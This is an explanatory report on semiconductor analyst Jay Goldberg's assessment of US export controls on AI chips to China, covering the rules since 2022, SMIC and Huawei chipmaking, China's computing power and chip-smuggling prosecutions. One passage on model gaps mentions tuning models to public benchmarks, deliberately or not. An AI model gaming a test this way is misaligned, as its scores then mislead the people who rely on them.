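# Jay Goldberg's assessment of US export controls on AI chips to China

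## Who Jay Goldberg is and what the US chip controls restrict

Jay Goldberg is a semiconductor analyst who writes the blog Digits to Dollars and assesses chip companies for investors. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. These restrictions are export controls, which are government rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology to certain buyers without a licence. Goldberg began commenting on them the month they came out. He has discussed, mostly in conversation and seldom at length, whether they slow China, whether officials can enforce them and what they cost American firms.

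### An analyst of companies

Goldberg worked as a senior research analyst at Deutsche Bank, then handled corporate development and investor relations at the chip firm Peregrine Semiconductor, and later became senior director of strategy at Qualcomm, according to his speaker biography at the Embedded Vision Summit, an industry conference. He has taken part in more than twenty initial public offerings and wrote a book about them. He lived in China for over ten years. His firm, D2D Advisory, advises companies on strategy, fundraising and acquisitions.

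Goldberg hosts The Circuit, a podcast on the semiconductor business, with the technology analyst Ben Bajarin; ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of Jay Goldberg* lists an episode from March 2026. He also covers chip stocks for Seaport Research Partners, an equity research firm. He still held that post on 10 November 2026, when MarketWatch's *Even Wall Street's lone Nvidia bear says forcing out CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that he was the only one of 73 analysts with a sell rating on Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

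Goldberg speaks as a financial analyst, and he has usually appeared alongside policy specialists. One of them was Bill Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who has followed export controls for decades. Goldberg adds a sense of how chip firms make money and how hard it is to manufacture in volume. He has tended to ask others about how the rules were drafted. In October 2022, for instance, he asked which agencies had done the necessary research and whether officials had thought through the consequences.

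### Who makes an AI chip, and how US rules reach abroad

Most AI systems train and run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the GPUs discussed here, using specialised software from American firms such as Cadence and Synopsys. Neither company manufactures its own chips, so both send their designs to foundries, which make chips for other companies. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and China's main one is SMIC.

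A foundry in turn buys its machines from a few suppliers. The Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply other chipmaking tools, including machines that deposit thin films of material and etch them away. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. The South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix are important suppliers of this memory. The last step is packaging, which joins the finished parts into a working component.

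The chip industry calls its newest manufacturing processes the leading edge and the older ones, which still make chips for cars, appliances and factories, the trailing edge. AI chips need leading-edge processes, but analog chips, which handle power, sound and sensor signals, mostly do not.

Much of this chain lies outside the United States, but US rules cover a good deal of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has two legal routes to a foreign product. First, a foreign-made item falls under US controls if it contains more than a minimal share of American content, as *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, explains. Second, the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that firms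 abroad produce with US technology, software or equipment. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai can therefore need a US licence even if it never enters the United States.

ASML shows how the first route might work. Soon after the October 2022 rules, the company told investors it expected to be affected less than others because it was a European firm shipping European goods. Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the chip newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, doubted this because an important subsystem in ASML's machines comes from a company in San Diego, which he was almost sure gave BIS leverage. Using that leverage would strain diplomatic relations, though, and the US government also negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to align their controls on tools with its own.

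BIS can also restrict sales to particular buyers through its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive US goods only under licence. This was the main instrument before 2022. The first Trump administration put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the list, and in 2020 BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to cover foreign firms that used US technology to make Huawei's chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that a listing covers only the named parts and subsidiaries of a company, and that Chinese firms have reorganised to avoid the restrictions.

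### The stated aim

On 16 September 2022, about three weeks before the new rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the reasoning behind them in a speech. American policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. Sullivan said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

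Official statements since then give several purposes for the controls. The Congressional Research Service lists keeping the American lead in advanced chips and AI, slowing China's development of competing capabilities (including defence and intelligence), and hindering China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry. Officials also cite China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which commercial technology serves the armed forces. These purposes can conflict, because a control that keeps a good chip out of a Chinese data centre this year may also give Chinese manufacturers a reason, and a protected market, to build a substitute.

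Readers disagreed from the start about how much the government was attempting. In *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers* (October 2022), Schneider put the question to four guests on ChinaTalk, his newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology and policy. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics read out the Sullivan passage and argued that the rules went beyond preserving a lead. BIS had set its manufacturing thresholds at levels Chinese firms had already reached, which looked to him like an attempt to push China backwards. Goldberg, another guest, would not say whether the policy was right. He first wanted to know, "what is the government really seeking to achieve?" He said that if the aim extended to civilian technology in general, this was in effect an economic cold war, and that hurting China's internet and car companies was different from denying it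 missiles and supercomputers.

His question affects how to judge the controls. They will nearly always look like a failure if the goal is to deny China's army any advanced chips, but they may look much better if the goal is to make Chinese AI slower and more expensive.

### The rules from October 2022 to late 2026

Unlike the earlier rules, the October 2022 rules covered a whole country. They required a licence to sell China certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the tools to make advanced chips. They also applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced computing and supercomputers. Chorzempa's reading at the time was that this rule did not yet cover memory or ordinary logic chips, so foreign suppliers still had some room to sell to China. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions made for China with slower chip-to-chip connections that put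 them just under the limits.

In October 2023 BIS closed that gap. It began to assess chips by their total processing performance and their performance density, which is roughly computing power per unit area of silicon, so slowing a chip's links no longer exempted it from the rules. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. BIS also required licences for certain uses anywhere in the world on behalf of companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. Nvidia responded with a weaker chip, the H20.

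In the December 2024 package, BIS focused on the supply chain. It restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to all of China, along with more chipmaking tools, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to tools, but exempted countries whose own policies matched America's. A month later the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have sorted countries into three tiers and capped the computing power most of them could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

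Policy then changed direction several times within months. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and the company warned of a $5.5 billion write-down, according to Sternlicht (2025) in *The only analyst on Wall Street who has a ‘sell’ on Nvidia*, published in *Fortune*. In late May BIS told makers of chip-design software that they too needed licences. It dropped that requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government. Some former officials objected that the administration was trading national security decisions for revenue and trade concessions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Beijing raised security concerns about the H20.

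In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip at the time, in return for a 25% payment. The Constitution bars taxes on exports, and the statute behind the controls bars fees in connection with export licences, so the administration collects the money as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them into the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them before they go to China. The tariff is due when they arrive in the United States. Under a BIS rule of 15 January 2026, officials review each application for such a licence individually instead of presuming that they will refuse it. The Congressional Research Service considers the tariff's legality an open question, and few parties have both the standing and the incentive to sue.

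US permission to export the H200 to China led to little trade at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of the chip to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then, the Chinese government was also holding chips back. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August under Chinese import licences, but most of the chips each company could buy had to stay outside the mainland.

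Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped and that the company had no current plans for more. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, reports that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The number of licensed chips that reach China therefore depends on Chinese as well as American policy.

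Two days after Kress spoke, a new Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access took effect. A Chinese company that cannot import a restricted chip may still rent time on one in another country. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers, and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final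 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says controls have tightened steadily since 2022 despite the reversals, "albeit in fits and starts."

In *No Red Flags*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) said on 4 December that they expected further legislation from a Congress worried about smuggling. At the time, US policy allowed licensed sales of one powerful but ageing family of Nvidia chips, blocked sales of the newest, and had begun to restrict renting chips as well as buying them.

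### Where Goldberg has spoken about the controls

Goldberg's comments cluster around moments when the rules changed:

- **October 2022.** The ChinaTalk panel with Chorzempa, O'Laughlin and Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group. Goldberg speaks about a dozen times, usually for a few sentences, on the purpose of the rules, China's record in chipmaking and the difficulty of keeping chips from its army.
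- **Around January 2025.** An episode of The Circuit with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk as guest, on the last Biden rules. The published summary mainly gives Schneider's views.
- **18 April 2025.** A second ChinaTalk conversation, this time with Reinsch, in the week the H20 restriction became public. ChinaTalk's *Trump's Semis Trade Policy* has Goldberg's most detailed remarks on enforcement and on Chinese competition.
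- **28 May 2025.** A short interview with *Fortune*, in which he told Sternlicht that US chip policies were "at best, chaotic."
- **July 2025.** An episode of The Circuit with Bajarin on the decision to let Nvidia and AMD resume sales to China. The summary names the topics and attributes no opinion to either host.
- **November 2026.** Comments to MarketWatch on the pressure on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his ties to China. They concern the company's leadership more than the controls.

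This report therefore relies mostly on the two ChinaTalk transcripts, which are two and a half years apart. The announced subject of the later one was tariffs, but Goldberg moved between tariffs and export controls, so a prediction about Chinese chipmakers may rest on the price of American imports in one answer and on a ban in the next.

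## Do the controls slow China's chipmaking and AI?

### The military or the whole economy

When Schneider asked the October 2022 panel whether the new rules were the right thing to do, Goldberg replied, "right for what?" In an early 2023 episode of The Circuit, he said American officials described China's military as their only target, but everyone in China assumed the target was the entire economy. He expected Washington to blacklist many more companies, because the policy people he listened to seemed excited about their "shiny new toy". He thought the car industry would soon show which view was correct. If the rest of the world had self-driving cars and China's self-driving firms could not get advanced chips, he said, those firms were "done".

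That warning depended on a complete cut-off. When Goldberg discussed Chinese carmakers on ChinaTalk in April 2025, he counted about 56 electric vehicle companies competing with Tesla and said that some, including BYD and Xpeng, were beginning to surpass it. He was talking about electric cars in general, but his description does not suggest that the controls had crippled the industry.

The 2022 rules gave the Chinese reading some support. Chipmakers label their processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer and denser ones, and O'Laughlin noted on the panel that some of the restricted metal-deposition technology was also used for 28- and even 40-nanometre production. If applied broadly, the rules could therefore severely limit quite old kinds of chipmaking. Goldberg later offered a point against that reading when he said in April 2023 that the Defense Department and adjacent agencies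 had heavily influenced the October 2022 rules (Welch and Schneider 2023, *Chips Avengers! CHIPS Act, AI, and Beijing’s Revenge*). He never settled on an answer, and in 2025 he was still complaining that the Biden administration's semiconductor initiatives had contained many conflicting goals.

### China's record before the controls

Goldberg also doubted that China was as strong a competitor as the rules implied. He told the 2022 panel that the country had spent more than $100 billion over the previous decade without getting any better at making chips. SMIC still trailed TSMC by as much as it had ten years earlier, even though it had been poaching TSMC's staff from the start. China's toolmakers were not capable, he said, and the country had no chip-design software of its own. It had thousands of successful chip-design companies, but they depended on TSMC as much as everyone else did.

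Federal Reserve data (2025) support Goldberg's spending figure. They put Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment from 2013 to 2022 at about $110 billion, with about $38 billion more for construction.

Goldberg's claim about progress does not hold up. In the summer of 2022, before the panel met, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Bitcoin-mining processor and found that SMIC could make 7-nanometre features. The last SMIC process the firm had seen was 14-nanometre, so Abt, in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, called this "a big jump in technology." Goldberg could still have been right about the gap, since TSMC was advancing too. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, put SMIC about five years behind. But he treated failing to catch up as the same thing as making no progress.

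Goldberg thought it reasonable to argue, though he didn't fully endorse the view, that because China was getting a poor return on its money, America should not stop an adversary from making mistakes and should perhaps let it waste $200 billion in the next decade. This is an argument against the controls, because a ban gives Chinese chip buyers a reason to make the failing projects work. China's equipment purchases rose from $22.4 billion in 2022 to $35.5 billion in 2023. At the 2023 rate, they would total more than $200 billion in under six years. SMIC's later chips suggest that a fair amount of the money was not wasted.

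### A wafer a day

Goldberg's distinction between technical and commercial capability has held up better. He said he was sure that some Chinese laboratory had a small extreme ultraviolet (EUV) system, the kind of lithography machine that prints the finest patterns, and could make 5-nanometre chips with it. This was a guess, meant to illustrate scale. Foundries print many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, and he said the laboratory could manage "a wafer a day as opposed to 30,000 a month." The first rate is about a thousandth of the second. O'Laughlin agreed and estimated that the output of China's whole academic system would equal three hours of production at TSMC.

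Schneider asked whether a wafer a day might be enough for missiles, which would mean the controls were really about economic competition. Goldberg conceded that keeping advanced chips from the Chinese army would be a big struggle, though he expected the army to buy them through shell companies instead of making them in a laboratory. His distinction therefore matters much less for denying China's military a few thousand chips than for holding back an AI industry that needs millions.

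Scale also depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Defects are spread roughly evenly across the silicon, so a larger chip is more likely to have one, and yield drops exponentially with area. If a hypothetical process left one fatal defect per five square centimetres on average, about 82% of one-square-centimetre chips would work, but only 45% of chips measuring four square centimetres and 26% of those measuring 6.65. A foundry that does well with phone processors can therefore struggle with AI chips, which are several times larger.

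SMIC passed the commercial test for phones in 2023, when Huawei put a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in its Mate 60 Pro. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (2023), SemiAnalysis compared one of the processor's cores with the same core in a Qualcomm chip that Samsung had made on a newer process, and found them about equal in speed and power use. SemiAnalysis attributed this partly to SMIC's good yield and Samsung's poor yield. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023), from CSIS, Reinsch's think tank, concluded that China was still short of the state of the art but that the gap had shrunk, whereas Goldberg had said a year earlier that it was not shrinking.

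AI chips followed. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (2024), SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei had run tens of thousands of wafers at SMIC for the main component of its Ascend AI chips. That is far more than a wafer a day, but the plant Goldberg had in mind would process as many in a few months at most.

Since then SMIC has made more advanced chips with its older machines. According to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor uses SMIC's N+3 process, a scaled-down version of its 7-nanometre technology that comes close to 5-nanometre without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (2026) found that N+3 matches the density of TSMC's N6 process. SMIC achieves this by patterning a single layer in several passes, which slows production and raises costs.

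In March, TechInsights judged in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that the same process could not viably make AI chips for data centres because yields would be too low, which is almost exactly Goldberg's distinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, reports in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) that Huawei's new Ascend 950 nevertheless uses N+3 and that one version was in mass production in the first quarter. Huawei shrank each of the chip's two main pieces of silicon from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably to improve yield. TechInsights seems to have identified the right obstacle but underestimated Huawei's willingness to design around it.

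### Whether China could close the gap

O'Laughlin disagreed with Goldberg's account of Chinese weakness during the panel. He said that YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, had a technology roadmap as good as its Western rivals'. SMIC had suffered from earlier American restrictions, and he thought the gap would have been shorter without them. He also said that China had only just adopted the strategy used by Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, in which the state subsidises a chip industry through years of losses until it catches up and eventually leads. He doubted that Beijing would mind earning nothing on $100 billion if it got a semiconductor industry.

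Goldberg accepted the history but replied that the last step, from closing the gap to leading, is much harder than the earlier ones, and that few economies have managed it. A few months later on The Circuit, he similarly described China as a little bit stuck in its climb towards more valuable products. He argued that the country would do better to build up demand at home than to chase self-reliance in chips, and that electric vehicles could support a healthy chip industry by themselves if they rose from a fifth of China's car market to four-fifths.

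The answer depends mainly on what SMIC would have done without any controls, and O'Laughlin has the better case on that question. Part of the stagnation Goldberg described happened under American restrictions, so it cannot show that restrictions were unnecessary. Later evidence also indicates that the controls play a large role. Because China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly 5-nanometre density or worse until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

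Goldberg's view of Chinese tools is better supported. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, found that China had made little headway in replacing critical American, Dutch and Japanese equipment. Fuller also found that Washington had granted licences for such equipment surprisingly freely, so the controls set back advanced Chinese chipmaking less than people first expected. No Chinese foundry has taken the last step to leadership.

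### The ten-year window

Near the end of the 2022 panel, Goldberg said that America had just bought itself "a ten-year window" and asked what it would do with it. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remarks, because if China is not gaining on America, the controls can buy little time. He did not explain how he arrived at ten years.

He cared more about how America would use the time. He worried that it would pour money into older kinds of chips instead of power systems, quantum computing and new models of computing. China was already building a great deal of battery capacity, and he did not see the same investment in the United States. One reader commented under the transcript that this was a false choice, because a rival that dominated older chips or rare earth magnets could do serious damage by cutting off supplies. Events in 2025 supported the reader's argument, as China's control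 of magnet supplies helped it win back access to American chip-design software.

By April 2025 Goldberg no longer described China as standing still. He said it still had a long way to go at the leading edge, despite persistent rumours of breakthroughs, and would probably need several more years. He thought Trump's tariffs had energised and sped up China's effort, and he noted that Huawei still relied heavily on TSMC.

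Forecasts since then broadly agree with Goldberg. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* is slightly more pessimistic about China and estimates that it will not make a chip as good as Nvidia's H100 until the end of 2027, five years after Nvidia. A window that closes in 2032 looks plausible for chip manufacturing, though its last six years are still to come.

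### Huawei's output and China's computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's sales will rise from 4.5 million chips to 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so the gap in processing power is wider than the gap in chip counts. In on-paper processing power, Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total of 23 million.

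High-bandwidth memory is the tightest constraint. Of the 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower type, and the rest depend on smuggled memory and a stockpile that Chinese firms built before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This is some of the clearest evidence that the controls slow China's chipmaking, though Goldberg hardly discussed this part of the supply chain. It also limits O'Laughlin's point about YMTC, because strength in flash memory has not given China the memory that AI chips need.

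Supporters of the controls sometimes exaggerate the gap between Huawei and Nvidia, though it is very wide. The Council on Foreign Relations says in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. But a hundred times Epoch AI's 2026 figure would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

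Huawei compensates partly by wiring more chips together. One of its systems links 384 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei is most competitive. Huawei's software is far less mature. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

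China's total computing power is larger than Huawei's output implies, because Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. Estimates vary with what they include:

- Epoch AI calculates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen over time.
- About 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026).
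- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) also counts computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. It arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about an eighth of the world total, with a plausible range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

Individual sites show a similar gap. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026). That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

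### The gap between models

Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. The usual comparison is indirect, between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and the best closed models are American. Since January 2026, the leading open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by four months on average, as measured by Epoch AI's index of model capability.

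That may overrate the open models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* (2026) used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure probably deserves more weight. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model.

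Even ten months is much less than the three to four years that separate Huawei's chips from Nvidia's. The controls appear to have set China back far more in hardware than in the quality of its best models. One likely reason is that a lab can train a strong model with a small share of a country's chips, including foreign ones, while serving that model to hundreds of millions of people takes many more. A chip shortage would then first limit how widely Chinese companies can sell AI. In line with this, Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, although lower prices and weaker demand from Chinese businesses could also explain much of that gap.

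## Can the controls be made to hold?

### Shell companies and the army

In October 2022, Goldberg said that China's army would buy advanced chips instead of making them, which implied that enforcement would fail. He told Schneider that the supply chain was "so porous" that the army could shop on the open market through dozens of shell companies and layers of distributors. A shell company has little business of its own and places an order so that the manufacturer never learns who will use the goods.

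Evidence about the army itself is limited, but it tends to support Goldberg's view. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips through uncredentialed companies, as part of contracts worth millions, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. That is too few chips to train a leading AI model, but C4ADS counted only those that the documents mentioned explicitly, and a weapons laboratory may not need many.

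### How many chips get through

The AI industry needs far more, and smugglers have supplied much of it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, with the rest imported legally or made in China.

The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted for doubtful allegations and scaled up for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both draw on some of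 the same press investigations. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the documented chips.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, co-founder of the American AI server maker Super Micro, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker named Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user, and a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun has pleaded guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

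Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation, uncovered a cruder method. In the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, prosecutors allege that straw buyers said they were buying for customers who needed no licence, and that workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to their part in the scheme, which involved exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of chips. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of their chips as having reached China. At around $30,000 each, those would be worth about a third of the total, so a fair number of the attempts probably failed.

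Goldberg made his prediction when little smuggling had been reported. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the House science committee in written testimony that he knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. Until then, Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good as the restricted chips for many purposes. By mid-2024, journalists had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million.

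### American companies and the drafting of the rules

Goldberg also said in 2022 that "the biggest force working against all the government's rules are US companies themselves." His example was Huawei, which was still shipping some phones and base stations four years after Washington began restricting it, and was "sourcing US parts somehow." This was partly because the Commerce Department had licensed Qualcomm, Goldberg's former employer, to sell Huawei chips for 4G phones in 2020. The license fits his complaint about companies that wanted to keep selling, and he noted that officials were already issuing waivers from the new rules. But the government permitted these sales, which makes them a different problem from smuggling.

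Later cases give him more support. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million, twice the value of the goods, in February 2026 for illegally shipping chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The software firm Cadence admitted that employees had transferred chip-design technology to a Chinese university that American officials link to nuclear simulation. Reva Goujon had suggested on the 2022 panel that an understaffed BIS might make examples of a few companies, and fines of this size look like that approach.

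But companies also stop smugglers. Gerut describes a case in which three men allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million through fake customers in Thailand, and a company's compliance checks stopped the sale. The Super Micro indictment lists the manufacturer's own compliance team among those the defendants deceived. Goldberg's claim fits lobbying, licences and chips designed to fall just under a limit better than it fits the black market, where BIS depends on companies to check their customers.

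Goldberg complained that officials had left very little time between announcing the October 2022 rules and applying them, and had hardly consulted the industry. He had heard that they deliberately excluded some industry bodies because of their lobbying power. If American companies are the main obstacle to the controls, that was a reasonable precaution, but it also deprived the drafters of people who knew the machines.

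Goldberg thought the rules were uneven, setting exact limits on AI performance in one place but referring only to "supercomputers" in another. Supercomputers were a poor example, because BIS had defined them by processing power and physical volume. O'Laughlin gave better examples. He said the rules described metal deposition in extraordinary detail but did not mention etching, and that their wording on ion implantation, which embeds charged atoms in silicon to change its electrical behaviour, could have covered every ion implantation tool ever made.

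Consultation with industry does not seem to have improved. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) describes the Commerce Department as stressing enforcement and engaging less with companies. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that fines are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Heavier fines give companies a reason to check their customers, but they do not help an honest exporter work out what a vague rule covers.

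### Huawei's route to TSMC

In April 2025 Goldberg told ChinaTalk that Huawei kept finding new ways to get TSMC's wafers in "a constant game of whack-a-mole". He said enforcement was very tricky because Chinese companies continually set up shell companies and reorganised themselves.

He had good reason to say so. American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but in October 2024 TechInsights found TSMC silicon inside one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. TSMC had made a matching design for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying it. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Two months later Allen reported that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of the main silicon pieces for Ascend chips. Huawei's 910C uses two of these, so they would be enough for a million chips, which is more than Epoch AI thinks Huawei made in 2025. A single failure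 to identify a customer can therefore matter as much as years of small-scale smuggling.

BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to treat any chip made on an advanced process as a restricted AI chip unless a trusted designer or packaging company vouches for it. A shell company therefore has to show that its chip isn't restricted, which is harder than hiding its owner. In April 2025, Schneider still complained that officials had left the TSMC loophole open. Huawei has since moved its newest Ascend chip to SMIC's process, which suggests that it can no longer count on TSMC for new designs.

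### A thousand inspectors

Goldberg wanted to give BIS and the Commerce Department a thousand inspectors to enforce the existing rules and look into the Malaysian companies "suddenly building massive data centers." Reinsch liked the idea but doubted that anyone would pay for it. He and others, including Allen, had been asking Congress for a bigger BIS budget for years and had received sympathy but no money. He thought even a 25% increase in staff was unlikely.

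Reinsch was too pessimistic about the politics. Gerut reports that Congress has approved an extra $44 million for BIS. For fiscal 2027, the administration is requesting a budget of $450 million and a staff of 1,077, twice the present number, which implies a current staff of roughly 540. Goldberg's thousand inspectors would have nearly tripled that staff. The request would add about half as many people, and Congress would still have to fund it.

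More inspectors would help only if they could tell the exported servers from decoys. Prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers before a company audit in August 2025, and that Sun later helped prepare some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, including the use of a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers. Allen cites an earlier investigation in which smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied serial numbers onto other machines. Both tricks depend on advance warning, and switching on a dummy server would expose it. Unannounced visits and checks that the servers work might achieve as much as extra staff.

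Weeks before Goldberg voiced his worry about Malaysia, *Fortune* (2025) reported that Washington wanted the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Trade data have since strengthened his suspicion. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs offices often record origins and destinations differently, which may explain some of the gap.

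Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, is the kind of firm Goldberg wanted inspectors to visit. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS thinks Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

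### Cost and delay

Reinsch's other reply to Goldberg was about what enforcement should try to achieve. He called it a cat-and-mouse game and said the greatest mistake was to expect complete success. He gave the example of Iran's nuclear programme. If Iran needs 100,000 centrifuges, a policy of allowing none will fail, but officials might hold it to 25,000, make each cost five times more and stretch the work from three years to ten.

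Enforcement has made chips more expensive for Chinese buyers, but far less so than in Reinsch's example, where the price was five times as high. In one smuggling deal that Epoch AI lists, servers originally priced at about $50 million resold for $103 million, about twice as much. In another, $180 million of hardware resold for $230 million, about a quarter more. Smuggled machines also come without Nvidia's service and support, which makes them less reliable but has not deterred buyers.

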